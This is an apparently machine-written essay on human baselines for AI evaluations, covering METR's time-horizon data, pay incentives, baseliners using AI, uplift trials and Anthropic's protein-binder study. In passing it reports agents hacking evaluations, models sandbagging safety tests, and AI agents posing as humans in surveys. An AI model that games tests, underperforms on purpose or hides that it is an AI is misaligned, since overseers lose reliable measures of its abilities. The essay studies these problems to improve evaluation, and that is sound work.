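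METR thinks the 1.5 hours is artificially low. Many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, or gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or interruptions. The pay scheme also gave them a reason to guess or leave early. Suppose tasks take four hours on average and an engineer earns the rates in METR's advertisement, $100 an hour plus $200 for a success. After two hours on a hard task, the engineer expects to need six more, with a 20% chance of success. Continuing would earn $600 in wages and an expected bonus of $40, or about $107 an hour. A new four-hour task with an 80% chance of success would earn $400 in wages and an expected bonus of $160, or $140 an hour. The engineer can therefore expect to earn more by leaving, which METR would record as a failure.

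Epoch AI accepts METR's explanation that the pay scheme probably caused some of the failures. Witkin sees the opposite problem, that people paid by the hour earn more if they work slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. In the same example, someone who finishes in four hours earns $600 without the speed bonus, while someone who takes eight earns $1,000. But hourly earnings fall from $150 to $125, so working slowly pays only if no other task is available. METR says its baseliners had other tasks to move on to, which weakens Witkin's argument but doesn't refute it, because some people may have preferred a familiar task to a new one.

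Witkin also cites evidence that doesn't depend on motivation. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. METR's own engineers were also many times faster than contractors at fixing problems in METR's software. Both findings suggest that the recorded times are longer than an experienced employee would need. METR now describes the time horizons as comparisons between models and newcomers, which is a more modest reading than Witkin's conclusion that they are meaningless.

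The HCAST contributor worries that the recorded times for hard tasks are too short. METR mostly stopped people at about eight hours and averaged only the successes. A task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would therefore get about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 100, because only the attempts under eight hours count.

The contributor trusts the times even less for tasks that nobody completed, which METR estimated. METR based its estimate for the contributor's own task mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and it paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. When the contributor reanalyzed the data without any of the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed, perhaps because models in early 2025 failed most of those tasks. That result is no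 longer reassuring, because models now succeed at many long tasks.

METR left out failures partly because it believed many had nothing to do with the tasks' difficulty. Rein said in an AXRP interview that failures carry information, but that using it properly would require more people per task. He mentioned survival analysis, a method from medicine that would treat someone who stopped after six hours as evidence that the task takes them longer than six hours. The method normally assumes that people don't stop because they are about to fail, but METR's baseliners often did, so it would need a correction.

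METR is right that 1.5 hours is a poor measure of what professionals can do. But the same explanation means its data can't show how often a committed professional would succeed, or whether a model is more reliable than one. A new experiment could settle much of this dispute at moderate cost. If METR assigned five people to each of 20 eight-hour tasks and paid them to stay until they finished or the time ran out, wages at $100 an hour would come to $80,000.

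### Other ways to pay

Flat pay gives people no incentive to leave a hard task for a better-paid one, but it doesn't reward effort, so many researchers add a bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies on how people make decisions with AI, found that only five of 88 papers mentioned a bonus without any base pay. The studies most often measured performance by accuracy.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of agents on office work, rewarded its human workers for speed but not for giving up. Workers could earn 1.25 times the base daily salary for efficient work, but a senior expert first checked whether each file met the requirements. If it didn't, the worker had to revise it, and the extra time counted towards the task's total. METR's advertisement also ties the speed bonus to success, except that baseliners share it if nobody completes the task. Unlike the office workers, METR's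 baseliners could abandon a task.

Prizes and reputation can motivate people when an hourly rate would not. The FrontierMath competition paid prizes to its best teams, and Anthropic's take-home test attracted more than 1,000 people because it could lead to a job.

The 2017 match between the poker program Libratus and four professionals gave the professionals both money and reputation to play for. They played 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em in public over 20 days. The organisers divided $200,000 among them, an average of $2,500 per player per day. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four.

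The professionals lost about $1.8 million in chips, but they still had a reason to play well to the end. A prize for beating Libratus would have stopped motivating them once they were far behind. The number of hands also mattered, because luck can decide a short poker match. The result is therefore strong evidence that Libratus was better than these four players when they were trying hard.

Evaluators can't easily copy this for research projects. Each professional played 30,000 hands, which let the organisers measure individual performance quite well. A month-long project produces only one result, and if pay depended on it alone, a participant could lose most of a month's income to bad luck. A reasonable compromise is a good hourly wage for a fixed assignment, with bonuses based on scores at several points during the project. This would keep people working on tasks they might not finish,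 and the scores would provide the performance curve that evaluators need. This proposal still needs testing on long projects.

### What can a handful of experts establish?

Most published human baselines don't include enough information for readers to judge what they cost, who took part or what motivated the participants. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that they need to be more rigorous and transparent. Their checklist covers design, recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. It includes items on whom the participants represent, how many took part, how researchers recruited and paid them, whether people and models had comparable instructions and tools, and how uncertain the results are.

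An evaluator with five experts can meet most of the reporting requirements, because it takes little effort to report how many people took part, what they were paid, how long they worked and how many gave up. SecureBio did not report how many virologists took part when it published their average. In a small field, though, a list of participants' employers and specialties could identify them. Evaluators working on weapons may have to give those details to an auditor and publish only a summary.

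Five experts are too few for a representative sample or precise results. If three of the five succeed at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among similar experts is 15% to 95%. If none succeed, the rate could still be as high as 52%. If people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the average time of three successful attempts would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

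Giving the same five people more tasks helps less than recruiting new people. HCAST's engineers made about four attempts each, so one unusually fast engineer would shorten the times for several tasks at once. Evaluators can account for this by resampling people rather than attempts when they calculate uncertainty. The interval will usually be wider, but it is more useful to a reader than a single number.

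### Cheaper designs

Evaluators can save the most by testing fewer tasks. If they choose five of the 20 month-long tasks at random and get three successful attempts at each, the cost at $200 an hour falls from $1.92 million to $480,000, not counting failed attempts. They can then use the results to correct experts' time estimates for the other 15. If everyone stops after 40 hours, the cost falls further to $120,000, but the evaluators learn nothing about the last three weeks, when people may overtake the model.

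A four-week project could be split among four experts so that nobody has to give a whole month. Each would work for a week, save everything and hand it to the next. But people are slow when they take over unfamiliar work, so each of the three handovers would add a delay. This design is better for projects that divide naturally into separate parts.

Another way to save experts' time is to automate the work that isn't being tested. In *TasteVal*, people and models only planned experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. To check whether this division held the planner back, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its results were about the same, at 0.84 times the experts' efficiency with the division and 0.80 without it. The check covered one model and no people, so the division could still affect human researchers differently.

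Reusing contest results is even cheaper for short tasks with automatic scoring, if the evaluator can accept the contest's time limit, rules and mix of entrants.

Experts can also grade work rather than produce it, which takes minutes instead of weeks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. None of the designs was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice of graders matters. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade fixes to METR's software, the engineers who maintained it took 3.5 minutes per fix on average, with score correlations of 88% to 91%, while contractors took eight minutes, with correlations of only 50% to 60%.

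Grading only an AI's work doesn't provide a human baseline, because it doesn't show how often a person's work would pass the same check. An evaluator could mix in some human work without telling the graders which is which. For the METR task, the evaluator could include evaluations that METR's researchers had already designed, so nobody would have to be paid for a new attempt.

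## Should the people be allowed to use AI?

Most strong baselines are meant to give people their usual tools, which for most programmers now include AI. A baseline that bans AI measures people working in a way they have largely given up, but with AI allowed, the score partly reflects the model's work. The FrontierMath competition banned generative AI, while Anthropic's hiring test allowed it.

### Developers who would not work without AI

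Banning AI can badly distort a study, as METR found when it repeated an experiment on programmers' productivity. In the first version, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The second version began that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that it no longer trusted the results of this second experiment.

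Some developers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. When METR surveyed those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person 20.

This made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 10%.

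In METR's raw figures, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, so METR's belief that AI was by then speeding these developers up rests partly on its conversations with them. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the effect of the missing people and tasks. Under assumptions that deliberately favoured high speed-ups, the overall estimate rose from about 6% to 20%.

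The study had other faults. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this kind of trial "now unreliable" and listed several replacements. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, should lose fewer people. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce developers' selection of tasks, but even more developers would refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of tasks altogether. METR also planned to use questionnaires and records of developers' sessions with AI agents.

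### The same problem in an expert baseline

Evaluators choose the tasks in a human baseline, so experts can't hold back the ones they would rather give to AI. Experts can still decline the job or quit partway, as METR's baseliners could. If the heaviest AI users decline, the baseline loses people like AI company staff, whose work the thresholds for AI research refer to.

This could bias the score in either direction. The people who remain may have stayed good at working without AI, or they may be the ones with no better offers. A well-paid eight-hour session would probably put off fewer people than METR's study, which asked developers to give up AI for half of the work they submitted.

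Experts who agree to work without AI may be out of practice. The LessWrong post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before language models. Its example is a task that took eight hours in 2024 and takes 20 now. Nobody measured those figures, but a slowdown of that size would make a model's time horizon 2.5 times as long without any change in the model. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would look like almost five months of progress.

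Hiring developers who have never used AI would avoid this, but few professionals qualify, and according to the post, those who do no longer represent their profession. Competitive programmers still practise without AI, but contest problems don't look much like professional work, and ones that take 8 to 30 hours are hard to write.

Old records are a better source of scores from people working without AI. Dyno's earliest results on its RNA task, for example, predate today's assistants, and they would be more useful if Dyno reported them by year. Few evaluators have such records for tasks that are still hard and still secret. Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, recommends METR's timed tasks for this purpose but warns that they are going out of date and that models can already do them alone.

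### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), all participants had to shorten the running time of the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

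The pilot fixes much of what went wrong in the earlier study. Participants couldn't choose their tasks, and nobody had reason to refuse because they might have to work without AI. Limiting active human time should also help account for the hours when an agent works and the person does something else. But the pilot used only one task, and a program's running time is easy to measure, so both the people and the models could check their progress. The speed-up could be quite different on research that depends on judgement.

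The speed-up can also depend on the time budget. Suppose people with the older model score 60 × (1 − e^(−t/4)) after t hours, and people with the newer one score 80 × (1 − e^(−t/4)). The newer group matches the older group's two-hour score after 1.4 hours, its eight-hour score after 4.2 hours and its 24-hour score after 5.5 hours, so the speed-up is 1.4, 1.9 or 4.4 times. If a newer model raises the highest score people can reach, the measured speed-up will be larger the longer the older group works.

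People worked with a model in both of METR's groups, so the 1.8 does not show how much of the work the people did. If Fable 5 could have made the same progress by itself, the result would be more a comparison of two models than of two groups of researchers.

### Three baselines for three questions

| Who sets the baseline | Question it answers | What the evaluator has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | How does the model compare with human ability? | A complete ban on AI |
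| People with a fixed older model | How much has AI changed what people can do since a given date? | The same version for everyone, and nothing newer |
| People with the model under test | Do people still add anything to the model? | Real use of the model, and separate runs of the model alone |

Only the unaided baseline measures ability on a scale that stays fixed as models improve. Without it, evaluators must rely on guesses about how long work would take without AI. *cyborg evals* mentions a programmer with a doctorate in compiler design who built a compiler in one to two weeks with Claude Code and thought it would have taken him at least two years unaided. That would be a speed-up of at least 50 times, but METR has found such self-reports quite unreliable.

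An older model is the more natural baseline for deciding whether to release a new one, because attackers already have the old one. It also suits Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, whose point of comparison might be a world with only the AI models of 2023. An evaluator could test for that threshold by giving one group of biologists a 2023 model and another group the new model. Using a group with no AI as the baseline would exaggerate the change since 2023, to the extent that the 2023 models were already useful.

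Evaluators could also multiply the speed-ups from a series of these comparisons. If each of three new generations made people 1.8 times as fast as the one before, the total speed-up would be 1.8³, or about 5.8 times. This total is less reliable than it looks, because the tasks change too. Once a model can do a task easily, engineers stop spending time on it, and an evaluator who keeps the old task measures a gain that no longer matters much. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* adds that companies train their models on work that is valuable and easy to grade. Evaluators would pick the same kind of task, so the measured speed-up will probably be higher than what engineers get in practice.

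A baseline set by people using the model under test is a poor measure of the model's danger, because a better model raises the baseline as well as its own score. The useful comparison is between people with the model and the model alone. According to *cyborg evals*, chess programs were better than the best players by 2005, but players with programs beat programs alone until about 2007. Whether people helped after 2010 is disputed, and since 2017 they have added nothing. A model can therefore be much better than every unaided expert while experts still improve its work.

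The gap between a model working alone and people using it can be hard to measure because a model rarely works without any human help. Anthropic had a group of Opus 4.6 agents build a C compiler with little supervision, but an engineer first built the software that ran the agents. Evaluators should finalize such software before testing and use the same version for the model alone and for the people using it.

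AI-assisted baselines are also cheap enough to make long tasks affordable again. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour on average would cost about $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. One of its suggested tasks, writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, would take an engineer without AI an estimated 80 hours. One attempt at each of 50 tasks of that length would take 4,000 hours without AI and cost $400,000 at $100 an hour.

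### Baseliners who secretly use AI

If a few people break a ban on AI, they can inflate the stronger baselines, such as the best member's score, much more than the panel's mean. Suppose ten virologists average 22% on a test, and two of them secretly submit the answers of a model that scores 55%. The mean rises only to about 29%, but the best member now scores 55%. The any-solver score, which counts every question that at least one member got right, is at least 55%. An evaluator who then tests the same model against the panel is partly comparing the model with itself.

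Software alone is unlikely to catch AI use. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents pose as people and each fill in an online survey 40 times. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all of them. A log of attempts to paste text exposed two commercial agents on every run but never caught the three that ran on the researchers' own computer. An instruction hidden in the page was the most reliable way to catch those three. Free-text answers separated agents from people best.

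The researchers told all nine agents to identify as human, and only one regularly identified itself as AI. The three local agents cost only electricity to run, and blocking websites can't stop a baseliner from using a local model.

An expert baseline has an advantage over a survey because the evaluator can watch the participants, who number in the dozens instead of the thousands. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes METR's baseliners as working under "persistent scrutiny". Evaluators can supply the computer, record the screen and keep phones out of the room for a session of a day or less, but not for a month.

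*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes AI agents that complete a whole study from people who use a model to refine or produce some of their answers. The second kind of cheating is harder to detect, because an expert who asks a chatbot for one hint and then does the work by hand would leave little trace in the result. The paper also warns that conspicuous checks for AI use can convince participants that it is common, which may change how they behave. Evaluators could ask about AI use afterwards and promise full pay whatever the answer, as Rilla and colleagues did in their survey.

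With a fixed older model, the evaluator can provide access and log every request, but must also make sure the model stays the same. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind and found that models can change during a study and that people in the comparison group can easily get AI elsewhere. The remedies included saved versions of a model and shared conventions for what the comparison group may use. Companies withdraw old models, so the safest choice is a model whose files the evaluator can download and keep.

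People with the older model have less reason to cheat than people with no model, but they may still resent having the worse tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two opposite reactions in comparison groups. Some people get discouraged and try less, which exaggerates the benefit of AI, while others work harder to prove they can keep up, which understates it. Not telling participants which model they have would reduce both reactions, if the models are similar enough that people can't guess.

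When participants are allowed to use the model under test, the evaluator has to get them to use it properly. If they consult it on only some of the tasks, the study will underestimate how much people could add to the model, or how much the model could help them. The evaluator can identify these participants from usage logs, and can narrow differences in skill by training people beforehand. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few more years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about performance after that practice, and can get closer to it by recruiting people who already work with AI every day.

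## What does it show when a model beats a strong human baseline?

When a model outscores a team of well-paid specialists who tried hard, its score can support four increasingly strong claims, but each needs a further premise. The score alone does not support the conclusion that the model can replace the team or that it is dangerous.

| Claim | What must also be true | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
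| The model beat these people on these tasks | The scores come from honest work under comparable conditions | Leaked answers, cheating, a lucky run |
| It would beat such people generally | The people and tasks are typical, and the people tried | A small or unusual sample, weak effort, tasks that suit the model |
| It can do the work they do | The tasks cover the whole job | Testing only what a program can grade quickly, leaving out physical work |
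| It lets someone cause a harm they could not cause before | The person lacked this ability and has everything else the harm requires | The person already had the ability, or still lacks materials or practical skill |

The uncertainty compounds from one row to the next. If the first claim is certain and each of the three later steps has an 80% chance of holding, the whole argument has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of holding. A failed step doesn't show that the model is safe, because even a model that loses to every expert can help a novice. Uplift trials avoid most of these steps. For example, METR's November pilot didn't require showing that either of its models could beat a person.

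Cheating can undermine even the claim that a model beat particular people. METR reported in June 2026 that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. A model that solves twice as many tasks as a team also isn't necessarily twice as capable. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but don't show how far apart their abilities are, since one extra point may require a tiny improvement or an enormous one.

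The inference from performance on a set of tasks to performance in a whole job is often the weakest, because tests tend to leave out work that is slow or expensive to grade. Witkin points out that METR itself listed five systematic differences between its time-horizon tasks and real work, one of which is that the tasks are scored automatically.

### Anthropic's protein-design study

Anthropic's protein-design study of August 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), includes enough detail to test all four claims. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target in this way.

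Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words on what an expert knows about running such a project. The models did the rest of the design work, deciding where on each target to aim, installing open-source design programs, filtering the candidates and delivering 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets, without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them.

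According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the models worked in two modes. In the first, each model worked on 14 targets at once and had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. In the second, Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time and had 24 hours and up to 2,500 processor hours for each. That limit is equivalent to about 100 processors running non-stop for a day, and is 2.8 times the computing available per target in the first mode.

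Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Adaptyv Bio had already held open contests on six of the targets, so the results can be compared with those of other designers.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest entries that bound | Contest results on Claude's reading list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) | Yes |
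| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (3.7%) | Yes |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | No |
| Nipah virus G protein | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) | Yes |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) | Yes |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) | No |

Claude's lead is statistically clear on the first four targets, but not on EGFR or 15-PGDH. It also did poorly on two targets that had no contest. None of its 90 designs bound to maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, and only three of 90 bound to BBF-14, an artificial protein.

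The evidence that Claude beat the contest's entrants is strongest for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. When Mythos Preview worked on that target alone, 12 of its 30 designs (40%) succeeded, compared with 3.7% for the entrants. If the designs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 23% to 59% for the model and 2% to 7% for the entrants. Some designs were variants of one another, so they weren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the difference.

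Claude's best design also beat the contest winner. Anthropic had the winning protein remade and measured on the same plate as Claude's. Mythos Preview's top-ranked design measured 3.9 nanomolar and the winner 45, where a lower concentration means tighter binding. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the winner had measured 26 in the contest and Claude's design came out at 7.0 when Shanehsazzadeh combined all its measurements. Even by those figures, Claude's design binds almost four times as tightly. The top design from Opus 4.8 measured 30, too close to the winner's result to count as a win.

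The comparison is less even because Claude's reading list gave it access to the results of the RBX1 contest before it started designing. The entrants had no such access. Claude doesn't seem to have copied known proteins, since 98% of all its tested designs had no close match in the main public database of protein structures. But it could have learned from the results which part of RBX1 to target. On eight other targets, at least 91% of its designs aimed at the surface where a natural partner binds, while on RBX1 only 14% did. Nobody has tested whether the contest results prompted that choice.

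Latent GDF-8 is a useful check because its contest results were not on the reading list. Mythos Preview still did far better than the contest entrants, with 14 binders from 30 designs, so the reading list probably doesn't explain the whole lead. This evidence is weakened because the laboratory ran the latent GDF-8 plate without control proteins.

The study offers much less support for the claim that Claude would beat protein designers generally. The entrants included non-experts, and the 3.7% is an average over everyone's entries. If the prize went to the tightest binder, entrants also had reason to submit risky designs that would mostly fail. It is also unclear how much computing power they had. In the TREM2 contest, some entrants were AI agents.

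Anthropic claims in its post that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts", but Shanehsazzadeh explicitly does not claim that the designs are better than an expert would get with the same tools and budget, because no experts ran a matching campaign. Anthropic also compares Claude's overall success rates of 22% to 35% with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Success varied from 0% to 80% between targets, so the choice of targets could explain much of that difference.

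Claude did one part of a protein designer's work, the days or weeks of choosing, running and checking design software, but the study doesn't show that it can do the rest. The laboratories tested whether the proteins bound, not whether they had any useful effect, and nobody determined the structure of a bound protein. Claude also had little way to tell when it was failing, because the computer scores it used to choose designs were nearly as high for the three least successful targets as for some of the most successful. A human designer would learn of the failure from laboratory results and try again, but the campaigns ended before any results came back.

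The study did not test whether Claude lets someone cause a new harm. It did not compare users with and without the model, and a molecule that binds to a protein is far from being a weapon. Shanehsazzadeh suggests that the same prompt could let laboratories without expertise in computational protein design run such campaigns. That is plausible, since the prompt worked on most targets without further scientific advice, but the person who set up the campaigns had Anthropic's protocol and support. A trial in an outside laboratory would test this better.

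### METR's tests of judgement

A laboratory can tell within weeks whether a protein binds, but much expert work has no such test. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR had models attempt some tasks that lack one. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of their work useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reported that they did worse than people. By contrast, models in the same update finished week-long tasks whose results could be checked.

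The argument test is better evidence that models trail people, because people took it too. METR's earlier evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 also included a set of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). If human ratings are the answer key in such a test, a model could lose marks for a sound judgement that differs from them.

The gap may also be closing. METR calls Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal notes that METR had only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

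Other evidence suggests the same. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the difference. It estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

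Those ratios are rough, since Naam had to convert between different measures and models. Employees may also give a model vaguer instructions than those in a benchmark. But conversion errors alone can't easily explain a gap that large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because they can check answers automatically. This likely explains part of the gap.

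A team baseline built only from checkable tasks measures the work that models are best prepared for and leaves out much of the work that teams do. On a real project, people also have to decide which problem is worth solving and when to abandon an approach, often when nobody can prove who is right. A model could therefore beat the team on every scored task and still be unable to run the project.

Adding judgement tasks won't necessarily favour people, though. Teams' performance also suffers most when a member with the right answer can't prove it to the others, so their scores could fall along with the model's. The evaluator would have to test both the teams and the model on these tasks, with graders who don't know whose work they are reading, and report the results separately from those on checkable tasks.

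A model with poor judgement can also speed up a team. Suppose 80% of a project's time goes on checkable work and 20% on judgement. If a model makes the checkable work ten times as fast and people make the judgements at their usual pace, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the model did the checkable work instantly, the project would be only five times as fast unless the model also took over some of the judgement.

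This may help explain how METR could find in the same month that models had weak judgement and a large effect on research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic as finding that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. The judgement tests are therefore good evidence about whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, but poor evidence about whether models have accelerated the research.

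### Is expertise what stops an attacker?

Whether a model that beats a team of experts is dangerous depends on what has been stopping people from causing the harm. If it is a lack of expertise, the result is strong evidence that the model is dangerous. Experts are scarce, most would refuse to help, and an attacker who approaches them risks being reported. A model that outperforms a team of them and answers anyone's questions removes that obstacle for many people. The developer can then no longer argue that the model is safe because attackers would still need specialists for the tested work.

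The opposing argument is that a team does more than answer questions. It also obtains materials, does delicate work by hand, and coordinates a long project. Written problems don't test whether a model can do any of this, and an attacker without these abilities may fail even with perfect advice.

The two arguments are easier to compare with some invented numbers. Suppose an attack requires four things, and a group with no experts has a 10% chance of managing the expertise, 50% the materials, 20% the hands-on skill and 50% the coordination. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

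| Group | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts; the model raises expertise from 10% to 90% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 9 times |
| Already has experts; the model raises expertise from 90% to 99% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 1.1 times |
| No experts; the model also raises hands-on skill from 20% to 40% | 0.5% | 9% | 18 times |

Both sides can be right about the same group. In the first row, the model raises the chance of success for a group without experts from 0.5% to 4.5%. The group still fails more than 95% of the time, as the sceptics would expect, but the increase matters a great deal when success means a catastrophe, especially if many groups might try. The sceptics' case is stronger for a group that already has experts, since the model then changes very little.

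The assumption of independence probably favours the sceptics, because troubleshooting advice, which the Virology Capabilities Test covers, can also improve hands-on skill. But reading how to fix an experiment is different from being able to do it. The best way to settle this would be to have beginners do harmless laboratory work with and without a model. If those with the model still failed, that would be good evidence that hands-on skill is a separate obstacle, as the sceptics argue. Their objection would be much weaker if those beginners did as well as trained staff.

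In Anthropic's protein study, the company paid contractors to do the hands-on work. Those laboratories were making harmless proteins for a well-known customer, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether an attacker could get similar help.

The sceptics' case is weaker in cybersecurity, because an agent can attack software without obtaining materials or doing delicate manual work. A model that beats a team of professional hackers on a realistic network has already done much of what an attacker would need to do. It might still be unable to avoid detection by an alert defender. METR found in June that agents were significantly weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries, and a cyber baseline without defenders would not reveal this weakness.

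In AI research, a developer already has the computers, staff and data, so a model only needs to supply the missing work. The main remaining obstacle may then be judgement, which tests with checkable answers don't measure.

### When is a low score reassuring?

Beating a strong human baseline shows that a model has the tested ability, unless it cheated or had already seen the answers. A model can have the ability and still score below the baseline, so a low score is reassuring only if evaluators got the model's best performance, using good instructions, the right tools and as much computing power as an attacker could afford.

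The protein study shows how easily a test can miss an ability. Several earlier design efforts had found no binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. None of Mythos Preview's 60 designs bound to it, but 12 of the 90 designs from Opus 4.8 did, even though Opus 4.8 is generally the weaker model. An evaluator who tested only the stronger model could have concluded that Claude could not design binders for TNFα. The 12 binders came from just four underlying structures, so a single campaign could easily have found none.

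The set-up also affected the results. On the 13 targets that Mythos Preview attempted in both modes, it produced 104 binders when it worked on many targets at once and 143 when it worked on one at a time with more computing. An evaluator who tested only the first mode would have underestimated the model.

Even when every design in a test fails, a larger batch might include some that work. All 90 of Claude's designs for maltose-binding protein failed, but if they were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/90)), with 95% confidence. At that rate, 300 designs would produce about ten binders on average. Many of the designs were related, so the upper limit could be higher.

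A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) says the February 2026 International AI Safety Report pointed to evidence that some models have begun to do this in safety tests. Evaluators can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's results with those of weaker models or by training the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, the earlier result was not its best.

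A score below the baseline is also less reassuring if the people in the baseline had better resources than the attacker. Suppose a team with a full laboratory scores 80, a model scores 60 and the attacker would score 20 alone. The model could still triple the attacker's score. The same result is more reassuring if the attacker is at least as capable and well equipped as the team, because the attacker could already outscore the model.

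Even then, the model might help by solving problems the attacker can't. In the study of pooled diagnoses by Zöller and colleagues, physicians and models did better together because they made different mistakes. An evaluator who wants to rule out this kind of help has to test how people perform when they use the model.

These conditions make a strong baseline a late warning for some threats. A developer that waits until the model beats a team before adding safeguards may act long after the model has begun to help novices. Comparing the model with a single expert, or measuring uplift in novices, gives an earlier warning. The team baseline can then help the developer judge how much greater the danger is.

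Low scores are also becoming harder to obtain. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that many academics were shocked in 2024 that the science test GPQA had cost about $100,000, and argues that tests hard enough to show a model's limits will keep getting more expensive. A developer that can't afford one may have only high scores, which don't prove that its model is dangerous, and so lack the low scores that would rule out danger.

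Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards in 2025, although they could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed a risk of helping with weapons. Such safeguards are sensible when the possible harm is catastrophic, but they also hinder legitimate users. When Anthropic published its protein results in August 2026, it was still blocking life science research in its most capable model and had not yet opened the access programme it had promised scientists.
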